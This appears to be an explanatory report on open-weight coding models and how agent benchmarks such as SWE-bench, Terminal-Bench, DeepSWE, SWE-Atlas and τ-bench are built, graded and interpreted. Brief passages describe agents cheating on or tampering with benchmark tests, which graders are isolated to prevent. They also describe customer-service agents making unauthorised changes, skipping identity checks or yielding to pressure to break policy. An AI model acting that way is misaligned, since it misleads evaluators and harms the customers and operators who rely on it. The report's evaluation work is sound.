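# Open Coding Models and Agent Benchmarks: What the Scores Measure and Why They Carry Over Unevenly

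## What is an open coding model, and what is it tested for?

An open coding model is a language model that can write, search and repair software, and whose trained parameters anyone may download. Many of the best-known ones come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Makers and users compare these models largely through agent benchmarks, which are sets of software tasks that a model works through in a real computing environment. A program then checks the result.

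### Open weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the program predicts text well, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines an open-weight model as one whose maker publishes the weights, so that users can run it on their own computers, study how it works and modify it. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, stays on servers that its maker or a partner controls, and customers send it text and get text back.

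Company announcements often call such models "open source", somewhat loosely. For AI models the phrase mostly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. Makers usually don't release the training data. An outsider can therefore rerun an open model on any test, as often as the budget allows, but usually can't check whether the training data included the test's answers.

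Open models are free to download, but only the smaller ones run on a good desktop computer. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the files of Moonshot's largest model at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after compression to four bits per parameter. Even the compressed version is far too large for any consumer graphics card. Most people who use a model of this size rent it from a hosting company or from Moonshot itself.

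In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counted over 100,000 derivatives, or modified copies, of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A published score applies to the original weights in the form that was tested. A compressed or retrained copy may do better or worse, and very often nobody has checked.

### Specialised models and general ones

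Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next is an example of a specialised model. It began as Qwen3-Next, a general text model, which the company's Qwen Team then trained further on code and on records of agents at work (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026).

The extra training prepares the model to work with large amounts of code and to use tools. Real software rarely fits in one file, so the model can take in up to 262,144 tokens (word fragments) at once, enough for many files and a long working session. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, for instance to open a file or run a command, in a format that other software can parse. A model that has learned a lot about Python can still fail at this, because the software can't run a malformed request.

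Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters but activates only 3 billion of them at a time. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many parallel blocks and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a much larger model with 896 such blocks, of which 16 process any given token alongside two that are always on. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, while the number of active parameters determines most of the computation per token. Qwen3-Coder-Next therefore needs a lot of memory but little computation for its size. The Qwen Team present its scores as competitive relative to the number of active parameters, which is a narrower claim than being competitive outright.

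In practice, "open coding model" also covers very large generalists with a lot of coding training, which appear on the same leaderboards as small specialists. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro handles images as well as text, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) lists financial research and 3D creation alongside coding among the areas where Moonshot trained it harder. The model card for its predecessor, Kimi K3, lists nine coding benchmarks in the same table as tests of legal research, spreadsheets and vision.

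### One run, from bug report to score

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It issues a command, gets the result back and decides what to do next. In an invented but ordinary case, someone who uses a free calendar library reports that an event that should repeat on the 31st of every month vanishes in months with thirty days. Programmers call this kind of bug report an issue. An agent might work on it as follows.

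1. The model receives the text of the issue, some instructions and a list of tools. A copy of the library, bug included, sits in an isolated environment on a server.
2. The model searches the code for words like "monthly" and opens the file that works out repeating dates.
3. It writes a few lines that trigger the bug. The output shows the cause: the code constructs the date 31 April, rejects it as invalid and skips the month.
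4. It edits the function so that the event falls on the last day of a short month instead.
5. It runs the library's existing tests, and two of them fail. Yearly events use the same function, and a birthday on 29 February now appears on the 28th in ordinary years, which the library's authors did not want.
6. It narrows the edit to monthly events, runs the tests again, gets a clean result and submits.

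The model only produces text, so it needs a second program, called the harness (or sometimes the "scaffold"), to act on that text. The harness gives the model the issue, runs its commands, sends back the output, trims the output if it is too long, and ends the run when the time or money runs out. The Qwen Team used six harnesses to generate practice runs: SWE-agent, Mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code, Qwen Code and Terminus. Claude Code and Qwen Code are also products that programmers use in their work. The full record of a run's messages, commands and results, in order, is called its trajectory.

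A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks plus a grader, the procedure that scores them. For bug fixes, the usual grader ignores the trajectory and checks the agent's final code with tests the agent could not see. These tasks often come from real projects. The Qwen Team, who needed many of them for training, took code changes from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open software, and split each one into the buggy state, the fix and the accompanying tests. They required a checking script that could tell the buggy version from the fixed one by running both. The human-written fix is called the gold patch, and an agent's own fix need not resemble it as long as the tests pass.

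The main score is normally the pass rate, the share of tasks that the agent solves in a single attempt. An agent that solves 350 tasks out of 500 has a pass rate of 70 per cent. Agents get no partial credit within a task. If the run above had ended at step 4, with the main bug fixed and leap-year birthdays broken, a grader that included the old tests would have given it zero, the same as a run that never found the right file. An agent also gets full credit for fixing the right line by a lucky guess, just as it would after a careful diagnosis.

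The Qwen Team's headline comparison uses five benchmarks. Three belong to the SWE-Bench family, in which the agent resolves issues in existing software projects. In Terminal-Bench, the agent does tasks through a command line, and Aider tests code editing. All five use tasks written in advance and results that a machine can check.

### The main families in December 2026

New releases arrive every few weeks, so any list of them dates quickly. The licences in the Kimi and GLM rows below come from the model cards for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* and Zhipu's *GLM-5.3* and *GLM-5.3-Flash*. The Qwen figures come from Zhang's (2026) launch report, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) covers the newest MiMo, and the remaining details come from Brand and Lambert's (2026) survey, *Latest open artifacts (#21)*.

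| Family (maker) | Recent open release | Size and licence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3.8-Max, weights announced for August 2026 | 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion active |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active; Moonshot's own licence |
| GLM (Zhipu, also Z.ai) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Zhipu's own licence; the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the MIT licence |
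| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | V4 Pro and V4 Flash, spring 2026 | Pro: 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active; Flash: 284 billion, 13 billion active |
| MiMo (Xiaomi) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | Apache 2.0 for the preceding V2.5-Pro |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 4, spring 2026 | Four sizes, from 4 to 31 billion; Apache 2.0 |
| Laguna (Poolside) | Laguna XS.2, spring 2026 | 33 billion, 3 billion active |

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, also announced an open release in August 2026. Laguna XS.2 is the only model in the table that its maker built specifically for coding.

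MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use. A company's own licence can set any terms, so someone has to read it. Brand and Lambert welcomed Google's move to Apache 2.0 for that reason.

The newest model in a family is not always open. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, its November 2026 flagship, but promised smaller Qwen4 models soon, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). Zhipu released GLM-5.4 the same month through its paid coding subscription, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Readers of a score for "Qwen" or "GLM" need to check which model was tested and whether it can be downloaded.

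### Who relies on the scores

Developers usually first see a model's benchmark scores in its launch announcement. Alibaba introduced Qwen4-Max by announcing that it had beaten Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). A high rank can make a model well known. GLM-5.2 drew wide attention in June 2026 as a cheap coding model and, according to Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (2026), as the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark.

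Companies that build products on these models have more at stake. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American firms that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three firms used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen say companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough to compete with leading American systems. They regard the trend as a security risk and want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

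Three hand-picked companies can show why a firm adopts an open model, but not how many firms do, and the chairmen acknowledge that much of the use is hard to track. People's Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reports 119.1 trillion tokens for Chinese models in one November week on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many different models. It also cites the Chinese industry ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide. Neither figure measures the number of users, since one busy agent can consume millions of tokens and one company can download the same files many times. The material the chairmen reviewed included internal evaluation records, so the companies had evidence about these models beyond published benchmark scores.

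A firm that picks a model for its score and low price may also find that the next version scores as well but costs more. The chairmen write that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Governments and laboratories also use some of the same kinds of results to judge what a model could do if misused. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs may also be good at exploiting them. The chairmen cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, which identified Zhipu's latest open model as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. Once a model's weights are public, its maker can no longer tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, as the maker of a closed model can. The chairmen say that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Testing lags behind these risks. *Open-Weight AI Models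 Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models and found only one whose developers followed all four of the evaluation practices it proposes, while most followed none.

Specialists can disagree about what the same scores mean. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, combined nine benchmarks to assess DeepSeek V4 and concluded that open models were falling further behind the American frontier. Brand and Lambert objected that a few of the nine benchmarks, including one private to the Center, accounted for the very large gap. But Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones in true performance, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

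### Close on one test, far apart on the next

Moonshot's card for Kimi K3, with figures from July 2026, shows how such disagreements can arise. Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 82.7 and 83.4. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 46.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.0. A buyer who saw only the Terminal-Bench scores would call the models interchangeable and take the cheaper one.

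The same two models are nearly level again on a third coding test, SWE-Marathon, where they scored 13 and 14. This is evidence against the idea that the open model was never as good as its first score suggested. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40 on SWE-Marathon, although it was barely ahead of the other two on Terminal-Bench, at 84.6.

Some of these differences in scores may have little to do with the models. Moonshot took several of the scores from other companies' announcements and from public leaderboards, and the models ran in different harnesses. The harness does not always matter much, since Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent. Still, the three Terminal-Bench scores are within two points of one another, and nobody could have predicted from them that one pair of models would differ by 21 points on DeepSWE and another pair by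 26 on SWE-Marathon.

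## How is a coding-agent benchmark built and scored?

A coding benchmark needs tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Open-source projects have thousands of them, because their public records pair old bug reports with the code that fixed each bug and, often, with tests that show the fix works. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for turning these records into a benchmark. Many later benchmarks use the same procedure, and others were designed to avoid its problems.

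### The original SWE-bench

A repository is a project's code and the history of its changes. Contributors propose a change by opening a pull request, which the maintainers merge into the code or reject. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib, and processed them in six steps.

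1. They kept the pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed a test file. About 11,400 remained.
2. They took the task description from the text of the issue. They added only comments that predated the first code for the fix, because later ones might give the solution away.
3. They divided each pull request into its test files, which became the hidden tests, and everything else, which became the gold patch.
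4. They rebuilt the software environment of the time. Old code often needs old versions of Python and of other libraries, so the team worked out by hand what each release of each project required.
5. They ran the tests on the old code, without the gold patch and then with it. A test that fails without the patch and passes with it is a *fail-to-pass* test, and one that passes both times is a *pass-to-pass* test. The team dropped every task that had no fail-to-pass test, or whose code would not install and run.
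6. They tried to remove tasks whose tests use a function or class that the gold patch introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue.

This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests. Django alone supplied 850 of them.

In the calendar example, the fail-to-pass test would check that an event on the 31st shows up in a thirty-day month. The leap-year birthday test would be pass-to-pass, because those birthdays worked before the fix and should still work after it.

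To grade a submission, a script restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's changes and runs the tests. The model gets credit only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. The typical task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test. The script therefore checks fairly thoroughly for damage to the rest of the project, but often uses only a single test to check whether the bug is fixed.

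On these tasks in 2023, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model read them and wrote its patch in one go rather than working as an agent. The best model in the main comparison, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks.

### SWE-bench Verified

By August 2024 the best agents solved 20 per cent of the tasks, and OpenAI suspected that many of the rest were impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether this is a mistake. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the maintainers chose in a discussion the agent cannot see.

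OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks, chosen at random. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject a correct solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either measure. Reviewers flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1 per cent for unfair tests. With other problems included, the filter removed 68.3 per cent. From the roughly 540 remaining tasks, OpenAI took as many of the long ones as it could, then chose others at random to reach 500.

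OpenAI acknowledges that this filter throws out some good tasks, because one strict reviewer is enough to remove a task. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 16 per cent of the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent of Verified. Part of the rise may come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed impossible ones.

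Most tasks in Verified are short. The reviewers estimated that an experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45. An agent could therefore score 91 per cent without solving any task estimated to take more than an hour.

Old environments are still hard to rebuild, even though OpenAI and the SWE-bench team packaged each one in a container, an isolated bundle of software that should run the same way on any machine. The research group Epoch AI tests models on only the 484 of 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, citing faulty tests and leaked solutions (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

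### SWE-bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) kept the basic procedure but looked for bigger tasks and less familiar code. They work at Scale AI, which produces data for training and testing models. They point out that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Every Pro task needs a change of at least ten lines, and the gold patches average 107 lines across four files.

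The 1,865 tasks fall into three sets. Scale AI published 731 tasks from projects with "copyleft" licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The team reasoned that this legal risk would keep the code out of commercial training data, but the code is public, so the protection depends on how cautious AI companies are. Another 858 tasks come from similar projects, and Scale AI keeps them private to check later whether models have become too well adapted to the public set. The last 276 come from private code it bought from startups. Outsiders testing an open model can run only the public set.

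Pro also gives the agent any names that a solver could not guess, whereas SWE-bench tried to discard tasks that depended on them. In one Pro task, the agent has to add Google Books as a source of book data for Open Library, a catalogue that aims to have a web page for every book. The instructions specify a function called `stage_from_google_books` and a warning if Google returns more than one match. People wrote these requirements by looking at what the hidden tests check.

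GPT-5 solved 25.9 per cent of the public tasks with the extra instructions and 8.4 per cent without them, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7 to 8.2 per cent. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid but different solutions. That probably explains much of it, but the agent also learns from the requirements what the finished feature should do, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A Pro score is best read as a measure of how well an agent carries out a detailed specification, and it is weak evidence of how the agent handles a vague request.

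OpenAI had recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30 per cent of Pro's tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces much of the problem to the pull requests the tasks are built from. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different change that works equally well.

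### Terminal-Bench: tasks written by hand

Benchmark builders can avoid this problem by writing the tasks from scratch. The first release of Terminal-Bench had 80 hand-made command-line tasks. In one, the agent had to build the Linux kernel from source. In another, it had to fit two known peaks in a light spectrum, but the agent tested on it used the wrong units and reported meaningless numbers.

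*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts for each task: a written instruction, a container to work in, a set of tests and a reference solution. The tests check whatever the agent has produced when it finishes, which can be more than a code change. In Terminal-Bench 3.0, the results include database snapshots, machine-checked proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores.

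Since version 3.0, the graders have run in a separate container, and the software copies the agent's results there after the run. This makes it harder for the agent to tamper with the tests and lets the team regrade old runs after correcting a test. Before a task enters the benchmark, human reviewers and a judge model examine it. The team also tests the task with the reference solution, a strong agent and an agent that tries to cheat.

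Building a benchmark this way takes a lot of labour for few tasks. More than 100 contributors and reviewers worked on the 74 tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0. The work continues after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Their corrections, released as version 2.1, raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed 8 tasks, fixed 19 and raised the time limit to eight hours so that slow runs would rarely fail for lack of time. Most benchmarks get no active maintenance, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by a contributor to the project.

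The version number now shows which old results are still usable. If the first digit changes, testers must run the agents again. If the second changes, they can regrade saved results, and if the third changes, they need to do neither. Anyone quoting a score needs to give the version number too. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8 per cent on version 2.1 and 33.8 per cent on version 3.0.

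### DeepSWE: new tasks for existing projects

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks based on 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. People wrote each task from scratch instead of taking it from an existing pull request. They also wrote the tests by hand, to check how the software behaves rather than how the agent structured the code. The task descriptions are short compared with the amount of code the agent has to write.

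The agents work in containers without internet access. In the results that Epoch AI republishes, every model uses the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts the full set four times.

The main drawback of this design is the time it takes to write the tasks. Somebody has to think of a plausible change, implement it, and write tests that accept every reasonable solution. Because there is barely more than one task per project, they also have to prepare a new environment for almost every task, while SWE-bench could reuse its Django environments hundreds of times. Invented tasks are also somewhat less realistic, since nobody may ever have wanted the feature, whereas a SWE-bench issue is a problem that a user actually had.

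### SWE-Atlas: checklists and a judge model

Tests can show that code works, but not that it is tidy or that an explanation is complete. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a rubric, which is a checklist of yes-or-no questions that experts write for each task and a language model answers. The benchmark has 284 tasks from 18 repositories, divided into three groups.

- In 124 tasks the agent answers a question about how a codebase works. The judge model compares the answer with the rubric, and every item has to pass.
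- In 90 tasks the agent writes tests for existing code. Its tests have to pass on the working code and fail after the grader replaces that code with a stub that does nothing. The judge also checks whether they cover the important cases.
- In 70 tasks the agent refactors code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Ordinary tests check that nothing broke, and the judge checks that the agent finished the reorganisation and removed the leftovers.

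On tests alone, every model would have passed 60 to 80 per cent of the refactoring tasks, but pass rates on the rubrics were roughly 15 to 40 points lower. The rubrics also separated the leading closed models from the open ones more clearly. Across all 284 tasks, in the same simple harness, the best open model, GLM-5, solved 24 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

An agent must pass every required item to solve a task, which makes the scores low and somewhat brittle. One question was about an email service that sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the application, created two contacts with the same reply address and reproduced the fault, but it failed the task because it did not test what happens when no contact matches. The average question has 10.5 items. If the items were independent, an agent that satisfied each one 95 per cent of the time would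 solve only about 58 per cent of the tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 1 per cent of good items, about one flawless answer in ten would fail. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs the question-answering tasks for its own index, reworded 127 of the 1,306 rubric items to get more consistent verdicts and has the judge vote five times on every item, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. One pass through the 124 tasks therefore takes 6,530 votes. Its scores and Scale AI's are not interchangeable because the judge and part of the rubric differ.

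### Construct validity

People often read the percentage that each of these benchmarks produces as a measure of "coding ability". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum condition: a score supports a claim about a capability only if an agent needs that capability to succeed. An agent that can find the answer in a file left in the container does not need to know how to program. A benchmark can meet this condition and still cover only a small part of the ability it is named after.

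Berndt and colleagues examined nine benchmarks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used to present their latest models in autumn 2026. Eight had enough documentation to show what they were meant to measure. The documentation stated this explicitly for only two, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, and the researchers inferred the rest from the tasks. Seven of the eight report a pass rate, and for most of them it is the only main measure. Passing tests on a finished change does not show that an agent can work out what a customer needs, design a large system, review a colleague's code or maintain a system over time.

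The researchers also looked at what the benchmarks record about each task. Seven had data they could use for this.

- Six of the seven name the repository. Terminal-Bench does not do so uniformly, because many of its tasks do not come from one.
- Most give a category, but the categories do not match. SWE-Atlas sorts tasks by the type of work, and SWE-bench Pro by subject, such as databases or user authentication.
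- Four record the programming language for each task. For the other three, a reader has to work it out from the code.
- Only two record difficulty. Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would need, and Pro just marks some tasks as hard.

The most serious gap is the lack of difficulty labels. Earlier studies cited by Berndt and colleagues found that agents do worse on complicated fixes and in large repositories. Without difficulty labels, it is hard to tell whether a model gained five points by solving harder problems or by failing fewer easy ones, or whether two benchmarks disagree about a model because one has longer tasks. The study is preliminary. One author did the reading alongside a language model, and the results do not show that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

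### How much of a score is chance?

Even a perfectly valid benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained. A different selection would have produced a different score. If an agent can solve a share *p* of all tasks of a certain kind and attempts *n* of them once each, the standard error of its score is

sqrt(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. For a score of 80 per cent on 500 tasks, the standard error is sqrt(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 0.018, and the margin is about 3.5 points each way. For 60 per cent on 66 tasks, the margin is about 12 points.

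| Benchmark | Tasks | Margin at 60% | Margin at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | ±11.8 | ±9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | ±9.0 | ±7.4 |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 | ±5.7 | ±4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±4.3 | ±3.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | ±3.6 | ±2.9 |

Some leaderboards publish such margins. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard calculates them from the same binomial statistics. Its top two entries scored 43.7 and 42.7 per cent, and the formula gives each a margin of about 3.6 points.

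These margins are, if anything, too small, because the formula treats the tasks as independent random draws, while tasks from one repository have a lot in common. Deng and colleagues found repositories in which every model solved less than 10 per cent of the tasks, and others in which some models solved more than half. So 850 Django tasks provide less information about programming in general than 850 tasks from different projects would.

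Comparisons between two models can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because both models attempt the same tasks and only the tasks on which their results differ matter. Suppose one model solves 415 of 500 tasks and another solves 400. If the first solved 30 tasks that the second missed, and the second solved 15 that the first missed, the difference is 3 points with a margin of about 2.6, which is just enough to tell them apart. If those counts were 65 and 50, the difference is still 3 points but the margin is 4.2, which is too wide to tell them apart. This calculation requires the results for each task, and launch announcements usually give only the totals.

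### What repeated attempts fix

Agents also vary from run to run, and many testers now run each task several times. Artificial Analysis averages three attempts per task and then averages across tasks, rather than counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of solving each task has a pass rate of 50 per cent, but in four attempts it would solve 94 per cent of tasks at least once and only 6 per cent every time.

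Averaging removes some of the luck of the individual run. It does nothing about the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. With *k* attempts per task, the standard error becomes

sqrt((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*)

where *B* is the variance between tasks (some are easier for the agent than others), *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task, and the two add up to *p*(1 − *p*). On 66 tasks at 60 per cent, three attempts would reduce the margin from 12 points to 7 if the agent had the same chance on every task. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the margin would stay at 12 however often the tester repeated the run.

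SWE-Atlas is a real case between these extremes. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's own harness, had a pass rate of 43.5 per cent over three attempts at each task. Raghavendra and colleagues give a margin of error of 3.3 points, calculated as if all 852 attempts were independent. But attempts at the same task tend to agree. The model solved 29.2 per cent of the tasks all three times, and would have solved only about 8 per cent that consistently if it had the same chance on every task.

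Their two figures allow a better estimate. If the agent solves a task with probability *q*, its chance of solving it once exceeds its chance of solving it three times in a row by *q* − *q*³, which is between one and two times the variance *q*(1 − *q*). The overall difference of 14.3 points therefore puts *W* between 0.07 and 0.14. That gives a margin of about 4.5 to 5.2 points, which is larger than the 1.6 points by which Claude Opus 4.7 trailed.

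More attempts don't fix a bad task, because a test that rejects a correct solution will usually reject it again, and a model that has memorised an answer can produce it every time. Testers also differ in what they count as an attempt. Artificial Analysis gives zero to a run stopped by a safety refusal, while the DeepSWE results exclude errors from the model's provider and count only the agent's own timeouts and memory overruns as failures.

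Sampling error can partly explain why GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were level on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 21 points apart on DeepSWE in Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3. With one attempt at each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two scores near 83 per cent would be about 11 points, so the tie could hide a considerable gap. On DeepSWE the margin is about 13 points even with one attempt per task, well below the 21-point difference.

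## What do benchmarks capture about work that takes many steps?

An agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, but most graders check only the files it leaves behind. A model that can do every kind of step may still fail when it has to combine many of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to have more trouble with long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge that a single step requires.

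### Five abilities and one result

Even the short repair of the calendar library drew on at least five abilities, and the final pass or fail reveals them very unevenly.

| Ability | In the calendar run | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right place | Opening the file that works out repeating dates | A pass nearly always means the agent found it; a fail leaves the question open |
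| Choosing tools | Searching for "monthly" instead of reading every file | Little, unless poor choices use up the time |
| Keeping track of state | Knowing which edits are in place and which tests have run | Little, for the same reason |
| Noticing and undoing errors | Seeing two tests fail and narrowing the edit | Nothing directly: a flawless run and a run with ten repaired mistakes both pass |
| Knowing when to stop | Submitting after a clean test run | A fail may mean the agent stopped too early, too late or at the right time with the wrong code |

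Much of what a benchmark score leaves out is in the trajectory, the record of the steps an agent took. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) compared an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, before and after extra training on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Its score rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent, but its trajectories changed much more. The share of runs in which the agent ran a formal test rose from 37.5 to 73.3 per cent, and the share of lookups that fetched something it had already seen fell from 22.5 to 14.3 per cent. The average edit shrank from 416 added lines to 112.

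The two scores don't show that the second agent tests its work twice as often as the first. The researchers note that a smaller edit isn't necessarily a better one, and they trained the model only once.

### Why errors compound, and why they often don't

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the steps are independent, and no error can be repaired. The chance that it completes *n* steps without an error is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37 per cent for 100 steps and 13 per cent for 200. The agent would therefore fail most tasks of that length, even though it would look almost perfect on short ones.

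Small improvements in per-step accuracy are valuable for the same reason. If the agent got 99.9 per cent of its steps right, it would finish 90 per cent of the 100-step tasks.

Real agents can repair some of their errors, which changes the calculation a lot. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *r* the chance that the agent notices and fixes it before it does any harm. The chance of success becomes

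(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

With one error per hundred steps, an agent that repairs half of its errors finishes 61 per cent of 100-step tasks. An agent that repairs nine in ten finishes 90 per cent, the same share as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

Programming suits this kind of recovery. A broken program usually produces an error message, tests can catch damage elsewhere in the project, and an agent can restore an old version of a file in a second. But the formula is still too simple, because repairs take time and can introduce new errors, and because errors aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands the issue at the start can carry out the next 99 steps perfectly and still fail.

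Agents seem to recover better when they can see that something went wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, for instance through authentication errors or faulty responses. Most of the 15 models they tested did about as well as without the faults. A failed tool call returns an error, so the agent knows it has to try again or find another way. Other errors produce no message, and some can't be undone.

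### Simulated customers and long lists of tools

τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a benchmark from 2024, tests agents on customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer over several turns, looks things up in a database, and issues refunds, changes bookings or processes cancellations. A wrong refund is harder to undo than a wrong code edit. A bug report gives the agent its whole task at the start, but in τ-bench the agent may have to ask for missing details, and it has to follow the company's rules even if the customer argues.

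Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check entire τ-bench conversations for four kinds of violation: failing to verify the customer's identity, charging or refunding the wrong amount, making unauthorised changes, and giving in to attempts to talk the agent out of a policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation across the models. An agent that skips the identity check may still do what a genuine customer asked for, so a grader that checks only the outcome could miss the violation.

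A 2025 audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was much higher on those tasks. The models' confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that answers correctly looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

Mehta and colleagues used a version of the successor, τ²-Bench, that covers airlines, retail, telecoms and banking. Their Qwen model scored 54.8 per cent on it before the extra training, but only 22.2 per cent on Toolathlon, which tests agents across a wide range of software. Toolathlon connects the agent to its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for programs to offer their functions to a language model. Its tasks fall into seven categories, including finance, shopping, office work and academia. In an earlier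 round of testing, the Qwen model solved half of the shopping tasks and none of the office tasks.

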